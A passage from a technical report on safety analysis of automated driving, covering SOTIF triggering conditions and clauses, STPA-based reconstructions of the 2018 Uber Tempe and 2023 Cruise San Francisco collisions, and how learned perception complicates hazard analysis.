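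A triggering condition that describes only one exact scene is useless for the rest of the process. The scene will almost certainly never occur again, so nobody can estimate how often cars will meet it, and removing it from the operational design domain would change nothing. If the developers add the image to the training set and the new detector finds the hatchback, they have learned very little about whether it will find the next grey hatchback. If any image can be its own triggering condition, every miss has one automatically, and identifying it does not explain the miss.

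The opposite mistake is to make the condition so broad that it covers ordinary driving, such as "there is a stationary vehicle ahead". A useful triggering condition has to recur often enough to estimate its frequency, and it has to make the error more likely. ISO's definition doesn't include these requirements, but it is hard to see how a team could do the later steps without them. It is better to treat the image of the hatchback as a clue. Engineers can vary the distance, light and background, and look for a group of similar scenes in which the detector does badly. If they find one, they have a potential triggering condition.

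A team may not find a triggering condition for every miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses one stationary vehicle in 200 when the sun is low and one in 10,000 otherwise, and that the sun is low on 2 per cent of approaches. In a million approaches, the detector misses 100 vehicles on the 20,000 with low sun and 98 on the other 980,000. Low sun is a real triggering condition that makes a miss fifty times as likely, but it accounts for only about half of the misses. A team that eliminated every miss in low sun would still have 98 left, with no condition to explain them. It could only measure that remaining rate and decide whether it was tolerable.

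### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. This gives four areas, which Patel and colleagues list as follows:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous, such as an ordinary car stopped ahead in good light, if the system reliably stops for it.
- Area 2: known and hazardous, such as the white trailer in low sun once the team has discovered the problem.
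- Area 3: unknown and hazardous. Any example written down here would no longer be unknown.
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous.

The aim is to evaluate and reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. If a test driver comes across the problem with white trailers, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. The car is no safer yet, but the team can now work on the problem. If they fix it, the scenario moves to Area 1.

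These categories suit a system that either always handles a scenario or never does. They are less suited to a learned detector that finds the white trailer 199 times out of 200, because neither "hazardous" nor "safe" accounts for both the 199 successes and the collision. The grey hatchback raises the same difficulty. The team already knew about stationary hatchbacks at noon and had filed them under Area 1, so it is unclear whether the miss revealed a new scenario or an unknown weakness in a familiar one.

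However, ISO's process does not require Area 2 to be empty. Under the standard, teams evaluate the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios, so a team can keep the white trailer in Area 2 and argue that a collision with it is rare enough. To make that argument, the team needs a collision rate, which the four areas do not provide.

### The process from Clause 5 to Clause 13

The working part of the standard has nine clauses. The table below follows ISO's contents list and Czarnecki and Kuwajima's description, and uses the stationary vehicle as an example.

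| Clause | What the team does | With a stationary vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specifies the function, its operational design domain and the system design | Chooses the roads, top speed and detection range |
| 6 | Identifies and rates the hazards, and sets acceptance criteria | Rates a collision caused by lack of braking and decides how rare it must be |
| 7 | Looks for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and evaluates the system's response | Finds the problem with white trailers and estimates how often it would cause a collision |
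| 8 | Modifies the function to reduce the risk | Adds a sensor, or restricts where and when the function works |
| 9 | Plans the verification and validation | Chooses between simulation, test track and public road |
| 10 | Evaluates known scenarios | Tests the car with white trailers in low sun |
| 11 | Evaluates unknown scenarios | Drives widely to look for problems that nobody has listed |
| 12 | Evaluates whether the evidence supports release | Compares the remaining risk with the acceptance criteria |
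| 13 | Monitors the function in use | Investigates reports of late braking |

The team may work through the clauses more than once. At the end of Clause 6, the team can stop if the hazard would injure no one or if people could generally control it. Otherwise, the team looks for causes. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, whenever the risk does not meet the acceptance criteria at the end of a later step, the team goes to Clause 8 and changes the design. The team then updates the specification under Clause 5 to reflect the changes. Under Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, problems found in customers' cars go back through the same process.

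The team also estimates risk more than once. It makes a first estimate in Clause 7, before the main testing, to avoid spending months validating a design it could already have rejected. It evaluates the residual risk from test results in both Clause 10 and Clause 11, then combines the results in Clause 12 to make a recommendation on release.

Under Clause 8, the team can modify the system, restrict the function, hand control back to the driver, or act against misuse. A restriction works only if the car can tell when it applies. The car can calculate from the time, its location and its heading whether it is driving into a low sun, and switch the function off if so. But it cannot switch the function off whenever the detector misses a white trailer, because recognising that situation would require detecting the trailer. For the grey hatchback, there is no condition under which to restrict the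 function, which leaves changes to the system, such as a better detector or an independent sensor.

An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, which ISO defines as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A criterion might be a rate of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value used to argue that the criterion has been met, such as no hazardous behaviour during a test run of Y hours. The standard's definitions contain no numbers, so the manufacturer has to supply both X and Y. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that the standard suggests analysing the system's architecture for insufficiencies but provides no concrete method, and that it gives little detailed guidance on rating severity.

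### An early application to a Level 3 highway system

Before the standard was complete, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration commissioned a study based on its predecessor, the 2019 specification ISO/PAS 21448. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, analysed a generic "highway chauffeur" with Level 3 automation, in which the system drives by itself but the driver must be ready to take over. They considered keeping in lane and changing lanes, and identified four hazards:

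- The vehicle leaves its lane or the road while the system is engaged.
- It changes lanes into a space that is obstructed or occupied.
- It does not complete a lane change and ends up between lanes.
- The system interferes with another safety-critical system that has higher priority.

If the detector overlooked a stationary vehicle in the neighbouring lane, for example, the car could change lanes into an occupied space.

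Becker and colleagues used STPA to find causes. They derived unsafe control actions and then wrote causal scenarios based on system limitations, environmental factors and foreseeable misuse. STPA and SOTIF were therefore already being used together in 2020, with STPA providing the search that SOTIF calls for but does not specify. ISO's 2021 draft also included an annex on applying STPA to SOTIF.

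The study sorts what it calls "triggering events" into two types. One type concerns the system, with separate lists for the camera, the radar, GPS and maps, and nine algorithms, including those that track objects and calculate free space. The other concerns the driver, who may misread the display, fail to recognise a situation, misjudge it or take the wrong action. This arrangement clearly shows which part of the system a problem affects. For a learned component, though, an analyst could easily confuse an event outside the car, such as glare, with the weakness it exposes. ISO revised its definitions for the 2022 edition, partly to clarify its model of hazards, and now distinguishes triggering conditions from functional insufficiencies.

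Becker and colleagues also proposed countermeasures, developed a framework for building test scenarios, and discussed ways to set risk targets, such as comparison with crash statistics or human behaviour. Their system was generic, so they had no actual detector to test. The study shows that engineers can carry out the analysis and get long, organised lists from it, but not how much of the risk in a real car those lists would capture.

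### Components with no integrity rating

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Exposure is how likely the car is to be in the situation, and a higher controllability class means that the event is harder to control. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. The rating below A is "QM" (quality management), which means that ISO 26262 sets no integrity level for the part. In driver-assistance systems, many hardware and software components that support learned perception are rated QM, partly because a driver is supposed to be supervising.

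Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that engineers wrongly take a QM (quality management) rating to mean that a component is harmless. ISO 26262 rates a hazard with severity S1 and controllability C1 as QM at every level of exposure, but SOTIF requires an assessment of the residual risk for any hazard above S0 and C0, however rare the situation is.

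Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway, so the system offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. Abbaspour and colleagues rate this as severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which gives QM. In their table, the same severity and controllability would give level B if drivers met the situation often. The rating is therefore low because the situation is rare, but SOTIF does not exempt a hazard for being rare.

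The example also fits awkwardly into the category of misuse. By ISO's definition, a driver who activates a system outside the operational design domain given in the manual commits direct misuse, whether or not the car can prevent it. But here the driver activated the system after the car wrongly offered it. A team that recorded only the misuse might respond by rewriting the manual. Abbaspour and colleagues instead require diverse sensing to confirm which road the car is on.

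They are right that a QM rating does not rule out a SOTIF hazard. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the rating concerns malfunctions and SOTIF concerns parts that work as designed. Their example shows that someone has to assess the risk, but not that the risk is too high. They assume for discussion that it exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they give no measured rate of wrong road identification.

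### The state of practice and the coming revision

Published research offers mixed evidence on how well teams can carry out these steps. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. They found no unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures, so two teams could judge the same countermeasure differently. They also found too little research on how drivers interact with the system. Many of the proposed methods had limited evidence behind them. One team developed its method on a single emergency-braking case, another had not tried its monitoring framework in real traffic, and a study of how weather affects vision covered only fog. Several methods also depend on expert judgement, so their results may vary with the people who apply them. The review covers academic literature, and manufacturers may have better methods that they have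 not published.

The standard is under revision. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The public description of the new edition repeats the scope of the 2022 edition and does not mention machine learning.

The current edition covers machine learning mainly through guidance. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the edition's Annex D.2, "Implications for Machine Learning", among the documents relevant to AI in cars. The annex is informative, so it contains advice rather than requirements. But ISO gave the subject more weight between the 2021 draft and publication by adding a row on AI-based algorithms to the table that divides topics among the standards.

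More detailed work is going into separate documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, includes a section on deriving safety requirements for supervised machine learning, which trains on labelled examples. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* describes another ISO project, which began on 2 June 2026. That project belongs to the working group on safety and artificial intelligence, while the functional safety group is revising ISO 21448. Given this division, the new edition of ISO 21448 may well continue to leave most of the detail on learned perception to other documents.

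## Two self-driving car collisions analysed by both methods

The white trailer and the grey hatchback are invented examples, so the detector's output was known. After a real collision, investigators have to reconstruct it from recordings. They have done so for the two collisions analysed here. In March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

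ISO 21448 would not have covered Uber's car because the car was a prototype, and even the standard's predecessor came out in 2019, after the collision. Analysts can therefore apply SOTIF labels to the Tempe collision only in hindsight.

### Tempe: an object that kept losing its history

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system was following a test route at about 71 km/h. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right at a point with no crosswalk. The road was dry and had working street lights. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over.

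The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's changing account of the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
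| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
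| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The system detected her in good time and tracked her until the crash, and it reported no sensor or system failure. However, it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted her path incorrectly. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI-based systems, machine-learned components handled both classification and prediction.

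The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and the typical goal for its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the history and treated the object as new. It also gave "other" objects no goal, so it assumed that they would stay where they were. Each time the woman's class changed, the software therefore discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

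Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it assigned no goal to a pedestrian there. It might still have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software finally recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres for no reason. After the second, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent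 the collision, not merely to make it less severe.

The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The recorded speeds suggest that removing the one-second rule alone would have helped only somewhat. The car was about 22 metres away when suppression began. Braking immediately at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate and had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Within both limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's limits, but its software classified her at that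 moment as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

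### San Francisco: a frontal impact taken for a side impact

Cruise hired two firms to investigate its collision. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from both reports. He points out that both firms excluded safety engineering practice from their investigations, and that Exponent's report is available only in redacted form. The record of what the software computed is therefore much less detailed than the one for Tempe.

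On 2 October 2023, a woman who was crossing against the pedestrian signal stopped in traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the adjacent lane. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, summarises Exponent's account of what happened next. The Cruise car detected that the Nissan had hit a person, and it slowed slightly just before it hit her too. It then failed to locate her, because she had fallen and the lidar could detect little of her except her legs. The car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

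The car could have stayed there, but its software had mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact, and it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car had wrongly identified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and its own position.

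The side of the impact mattered because it affected what a Cruise car did after a collision. According to a recall report published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car would either remain stationary or pull over out of traffic, depending on factors such as who else was involved, whether the impact was at the front or the side, and how severe it seemed. The report describes the defect as a pullover "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", which could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The recall, filed on 7 November 2023, covered software versions on 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA's record of a separate investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians.

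Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. That may be true of how the Nissan threw the woman, but a person standing in the next lane is already a reason to consider slowing down. An STPA team would ask at what distance and speed a car should pass someone in that position. The pullover is a separate matter because it began after the car had stopped.

### The same events in the terms of each method

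The table below splits the Tempe collision into two unsafe control actions, or commands that led to a hazard in their context. In the first, the car did not brake while its software predicted the wrong path. In the second, it did not brake hard after the software had recognised the danger.

| | Tempe, before the emergency | Tempe, during the emergency | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The driving computer does not command braking when a person is walking into the car's lane | It does not command hard braking when a person is in the lane just ahead and the operator is not watching | It commands the car to pull over when a person is underneath it |
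| False belief | The object will stand still or continue along the next lane | The operator is ready to take over | The impact was at the side, and the way is clear |
| Loss scenario | The class keeps changing, the software ignores the earlier positions each time, and its predicted path stays outside the car's lane | The software waits a second in case of a false alarm, then only slows gradually because hard braking can no longer prevent the collision | The lidar loses most of the woman, the software infers a side impact, and its rules then allow a pullover |
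| Functional insufficiency | Performance: unstable classification. Specification: discarded history and no goal for crossing away from a crosswalk | Specification: no hard braking to reduce severity and no check on the operator's attention | Performance: wrong location for the woman and the impact. Specification: movement allowed while a struck person's position is unknown |
| Triggering condition | A person pushes a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk | No separate one outside the car, since the earlier error delayed recognition | A person lies low in the car's path after a collision |

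The "false beliefs" in the table are partly interpretation. A system that withholds braking so that a person can take over works only if that person is paying attention. An analyst can treat this assumption as part of the process model even if Uber's software never stored a value such as "operator ready". Uber used the car's inward-facing camera to review operators' behaviour afterwards. The camera did not give the driving computer the feedback it needed about the operator's attention.

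SOTIF is harder to apply to the middle column. The software had detected something in its lane and followed its specification, so no outside condition triggered a new perception error. An analyst could call the operator's inattention indirect misuse, which explains why the operator didn't brake but not why the car delayed braking. STPA handles the delay more naturally, as a flawed control algorithm and missing feedback.

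For the collision in the first column, SOTIF directs analysts to the more useful question, which is what kinds of scene make the classifier's labels unstable. STPA leads them to a classifier whose labels keep changing, and they must then find out why. A SOTIF team would look for a recurring condition, such as people pushing bicycles, prams or shopping trolleys, and test its effect on the labels. A woman with a bicycle combines features of two of the system's classes, which is a plausible reason for the confusion. But the label changes during one approach don't show how often bicycles cause this, or whether her bicycle did.

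### Perception errors and missing requirements

One way to separate the two is to change one of them in imagination and leave the other alone.

If the Tempe car's software had kept the woman's earlier positions each time her label changed, it would have had several seconds of data showing her moving steadily across the road, and a good chance of predicting her path despite the changing labels. If the rules had stayed the same but the classifier had recognised her as a pedestrian from the start, the software would have kept her history and might have predicted the crossing from her speed. Either change might have prevented the collision, so it makes little sense to single out perception or the requirements as the cause.

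The unstable classification was a perception error, because each label can be compared with the woman who was actually there. Discarding the history was a design decision that made a tolerable perception error dangerous. The missing goal for jaywalkers was a gap in the specification that a perfect classifier would not have closed. The limits on emergency braking were also a problem with the requirements, but the problem was in what the engineers had written rather than in what they had omitted.

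The San Francisco collision can be analysed in the same way. If the software had correctly registered a frontal impact, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. It would also have stayed if its rules had forbidden it to move after hitting a person until it had established where that person was. The software could follow such a rule even if the lidar couldn't see under the bumper, provided it kept a record of the person and treated a lost detection as a reason to wait. The Cruise car had registered the Nissan's collision with a pedestrian moments earlier, so it had some evidence that somebody might be nearby.

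Both companies were also guarding against the real hazard of a car stopping or braking unnecessarily. Uber suppressed braking so that its cars wouldn't react to phantom obstacles, and Cruise's cars pulled over after a collision so that they wouldn't block traffic. The NTSB found that, excluding the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These figures don't show that needless braking caused any of the crashes, but they make it understandable that engineers would want some protection against it.

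STPA is well suited to analysing this conflict. A team studying Uber's suppression rule would list both "brakes hard with no obstacle ahead" and "does not brake hard with a person ahead", and would have to justify a delay that makes the first less likely but the second more likely. A team that analysed only false detections could easily conclude that the delay simply made the car safer.

### A published STAMP analysis of Tempe

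A published analysis of the Tempe collision uses CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory), which applies the same accident model as STPA to past accidents. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), written for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, compares eight methods on the case.

His CAST diagram runs from international standards bodies down to the car. At the top, he finds no standards for safe vehicle automation, and below that no regulations for testing it. Uber's training did not guard against operators using their phones. In the car itself, nothing warned the operator about the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. He concludes that there were failures at every level, mainly of control rather than feedback.

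This conclusion deserves somewhat less weight. Stanton finished his analysis eight months before the final accident report, using press coverage and a short preliminary report. His analysis mentions neither the discarded history nor the one-second suppression. His diagram shows the software as a single box, "vehicle automation", and one entry, "early misclassification", covers all the software's changing classifications. If an analyst splits that box into a classifier, a tracker and a planner, the information passing between them counts as feedback, and some of it was plainly inadequate. How much of an accident an analyst attributes to feedback therefore depends partly on how detailed the diagram is.

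The breadth of the diagram also affected its results. Stanton's examples of potential recommendations, which he bases on another of the eight methods, don't address how the software classified or tracked people, so they would not help a perception engineer fix the tracker. They include new laws, better street lighting, two drivers in each car, and leaving the factory safety systems switched on. Some of these are good proposals, and the last would have provided a second chance to detect the woman whatever the classifier did.

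Stanton and two other human factors experts rated CAST as hard to use, but as one of only two methods that covered every level of the system. They preferred the other, AcciMap, which charts decisions and events at each level of society. Their tables list no evidence on CAST's reliability or validity. Three experts judging eight analyses of a single collision can't establish which method is better, especially as Stanton helped to develop one of the methods.

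The wider view is useful for analysing the San Francisco collision, where a regulator also lacked feedback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, saying that Cruise had not told it about the pullover and the dragging. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, says that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff meant to show the full video and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't point out the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the department saw.

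In STAMP terms, the regulator was a controller with an incomplete process model, and it got its feedback through a video call whose participants had not checked that the message had arrived. SOTIF has a clause on monitoring cars in use, but looking for insufficiencies and triggering conditions would not lead an analyst to examine that call.

### What an analysis beforehand could have found

A loss scenario is easy to write once the analyst knows whom the car hit. A team working before the collision would have had the fatal scenario on a list with hundreds of harmless ones. A fairer test is to credit the methods only with findings that follow from what the company knew or could have looked up at the time.

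Jaywalking easily passes this test. Uber taught its operators to scan for jaywalkers and had them practise with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing, although a later passage of the accident report says "occasionally". The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Anyone filling in a context table for "brake" could have included a person in the road away from a crosswalk. An engineer who compared that row with the prediction software would have found no matching goal. A SOTIF team listing the road users in the operational design domain should have found the same gap.

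The emergency rules pass too, because Uber's engineers had written them. STPA's "too late" type leads directly to the one-second delay, in which a car at 71 km/h travels about 20 metres. The team would then have had to defend its reliance on the operator, which the company's records made difficult. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. In autumn 2017, it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

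Uber had also disabled the car's independent safeguard, Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, whenever its own system was in control. It did so partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and partly because the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash. An STPA team that found "the input does not adequately indicate a person" would have looked for a design change that dealt with the whole scenario, and Volvo's system, already fitted to the car, was a candidate.

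Some evidence suggests that Volvo's system would have worked. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, which removes most of the perception problem this report examines. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, is better evidence. It used the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

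The discarded history is a harder case because the methods could have led a team to it but were unlikely to. A team could have found it by asking the tracker's developers what happens to an object's record when its class changes. That question is obvious now, and STPA's guidance on beliefs that stop updating too soon points towards it, but somebody would have had to look inside the "perception" box and know enough about the code to ask.

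Nobody could have deduced from a diagram that the classifier would switch between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". To find this out, a team would have needed recordings of people pushing bicycles, preferably at night and from the side. After the crash, Uber reran the scene with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber's engineers knew by then exactly which scene the software had to handle, so this result is little evidence that it would also handle a different one, such as a person pushing a pram.

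Before the San Francisco collision, almost nobody would have listed "a human driver throws a pedestrian under our car from the next lane" as a scenario, but a team using STPA could have found the unsafe command without it. Cruise had already decided that its cars would sometimes move off after a collision, so the team would only have had to ask when moving off would be dangerous. One early answer is "when a person is under the car", whether the person was thrown there, fell off a bicycle or was lying in the road. The rule to stay put could have followed from that answer.

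*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues for a similar but more general requirement that a vehicle have an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out of its operational design domain. Staying stopped after hitting a person is one such response, although on a fast road it would expose the car and the injured person to following traffic.

SOTIF would have reached the San Francisco case differently, through the known limits of the sensors. Engineers can calculate from a lidar's mounting position which parts of the road near the bumper it cannot cover, and a person lying there is a potential triggering condition. The mistaken side impact would have been harder to find. To discover that the software could register a collision with a low body at the front as a side impact, Cruise's engineers would probably have had to hit dummies in various positions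 and compare the software's estimate with the real point of contact.

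## What changes when perception is learned from data

Engineers developed hazard analysis for valves, relays and hand-written programs, and some of its assumptions fit a trained network badly. An engineer reading Uber's code could have found the rule that discarded an object's history, but not the classifier's unstable labels, because no line of code produced them.

### Four premises of classical analysis

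According to Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, analysts can treat a traditional component as a single unit because engineers understand its specification and implementation well. Spelled out, that understanding rests on four premises:

1. Someone has specified what correct behaviour is.
2. A part's failure modes follow from its design.
3. An engineer can find the cause of an error by inspecting the part.
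4. An error is an event, which either happens or does not, and not a rate.

For a neural network used as a detector, labelled images stand in for the specification, but they are examples rather than a rule. Engineers can also set measurable requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, requires a detector to find stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, and to place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. A team can test that, but a detection rate does not specify what the detector must do on any individual image.

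An engineer can tell from a valve's drawing that it can stick open, stick shut or leak. The design of a learned detector also determines the kinds of error it can make, but it reveals almost nothing about the conditions in which they occur. Whatever its weights, a detector that outputs labelled boxes can only miss an object, add one, put one in the wrong place or give it the wrong label. But two detectors with the same architecture can fail on quite different images, because training gave them different weights. In Hawkins's example, the developers train many candidate models from the same data, and no two are alike.

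A network differs from a valve most in how hard it is to inspect. Its file contains millions of weights, and no single one is responsible for recognizing trailers. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that developers choose the architecture and the datasets but do not control, and at times do not understand, what the model learns. Developers usually respond by inspecting the data instead. In Hawkins's example, they count images by weather and find too few with heavy rain, without examining any weights. However, a gap in the data is only a possible cause of a particular miss. To show that it was the cause, the developers have to add images, retrain the network and see whether the miss goes away. Even this test is slightly confounded, since retraining may change every weight in the network.

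Of the four claims, the one about rates is the weakest complaint about neural networks, because radar and human lookouts also miss things at some rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes learned components from others only where necessary, because its statistical methods turned out to be largely independent of the technology. It makes an exception for over-fitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Error rates are therefore a feature of perception in general, whether or not it is learned. Learning makes them easier to measure wrongly, because developers can test the detector on images they have already used to tune it.

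### Whether STPA needs new parts

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems. One was a linear regression, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Another used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was a group of text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each system, the researchers drew three boundaries, which covered activities such as data collection, model development and use. They then drew a control diagram for each boundary.

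They conclude that the concepts and steps of STPA apply readily with a few adaptations, which they set out in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). In PHASE, a controller can be a team, a control action can be a decision about a dataset, and feedback can be an evaluation score. Unsafe control actions come from malfunctioning controllers, poor design decisions, misuse, and teams that fail to communicate. For the sepsis system, the data team might choose input variables that already reflect the doctors' suspicions. The model would then look good in tests by reproducing what the doctors already knew.

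One recurring cause was that the people who build a model often use a dataset that a different group collected earlier, and give that group no feedback. Detectors can have the same problem. PHASE also faces the old difficulty of where to draw a component whose output others may ignore. The sepsis alarm counts as feedback if the doctor may disregard it, and as a control action if hospital rules require the doctor to act on it.

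This is fairly weak evidence for learned perception. None of the three systems perceives a road, and the linear regression is not a neural network. The lead author carried out the analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and subject experts were consulted as a check. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline. The case studies show that someone can carry out the steps on an AI system, but they do not measure how many of its dangers the steps find.

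Qi and colleagues searched for papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components, found 144, and kept the 31 that really combined the two subjects. Of these, 29 modelled only the system in operation, and two also modelled its development. All 31 treated the learned component as a single box. Qi and colleagues argue that an analyst who examines only the finished system cannot fully understand it, because an error may be caused by the data, the architecture or the training. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment, and it splits the network into its layers.

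Much of this dispute is about terminology. The survey shows which control structures analysts drew, but STPA has always allowed those structures to include manufacturers and regulators. Qi and colleagues say that the original method cannot identify developers' mistakes without the added loops. Rismani and colleagues found such mistakes with the ordinary steps because they had included the developers in the system they analyzed. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, takes a middle position. It says that the steps map clearly onto engineered components, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for trained networks.

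The main disagreement is about how to treat the inside of the network. Rismani and colleagues hold that an STPA boundary should enclose something that somebody controls. Nobody directly controls what a model learns, so they see limits to drawing a boundary around the model itself, whereas DeepSTPA draws one there.

### The emergency-braking comparison

Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA study of automatic emergency braking, which had modelled a minimal system of sensors, controller and actuators, to show what the extra loops contribute. They applied DeepSTPA to a braking system built on a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each available action so that the software can pick the action with the highest estimate. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, the actions might be braking hard, braking gently and not braking.

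The learned part is therefore a driving policy and not a detector. It does the planner's job, and an error in it is a bad decision about the road, which may or may not follow from a false belief. Because the network learns in simulation, the stage that would normally prepare data instead prepares an environment, in which developers write the reward function and build the scenarios. The losses to prevent were damage to the vehicle, damage to its surroundings and injury to people. The analysis gives five unsafe control actions as examples:

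| Unsafe control action | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| Developers write an incomplete reward function, for instance by neglecting a secondary goal | Preparing the environment |
| Developers choose wrong hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training | Training |
| The braking component does not give the correct action signal | Operation |
| A layer scans the input with too large a window or step and extracts too little information | Inside the network |
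| The network's estimate of the best action's value differs from the true value | Inside the network |

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary STPA easily finds the missing action signal, but they credit the added loops with finding the others. They suggest four causes for the wrong value estimate: poor generalisation, a bad balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, a need for too many training examples, and rewards that come too rarely. Their safety requirements address these causes with standard training techniques, such as more varied training data, replaying past experience and adding intermediate rewards.

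They then rated the two methods on six attributes. DeepSTPA identified hazards and causes "comprehensively", while STPA did so "partially". DeepSTPA covered the learned model as well as hardware and software, and development as well as operation. They rated its difficulty "high", along with its time and cost, and rated both "low" for STPA.

These ratings deserve little weight because the developers assigned them, they are in words instead of counts, and no second team repeated the analysis. The baseline also came from a paper that had not set out to model a learned system. Qi and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. The comparison does not identify a dangerous braking error that the braking system's developers had overlooked.

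Some of the entries are also incomplete by the handbook's standard. "Wrong hyperparameters", for example, lacks a context and gives no way to recognise which hyperparameters are wrong.

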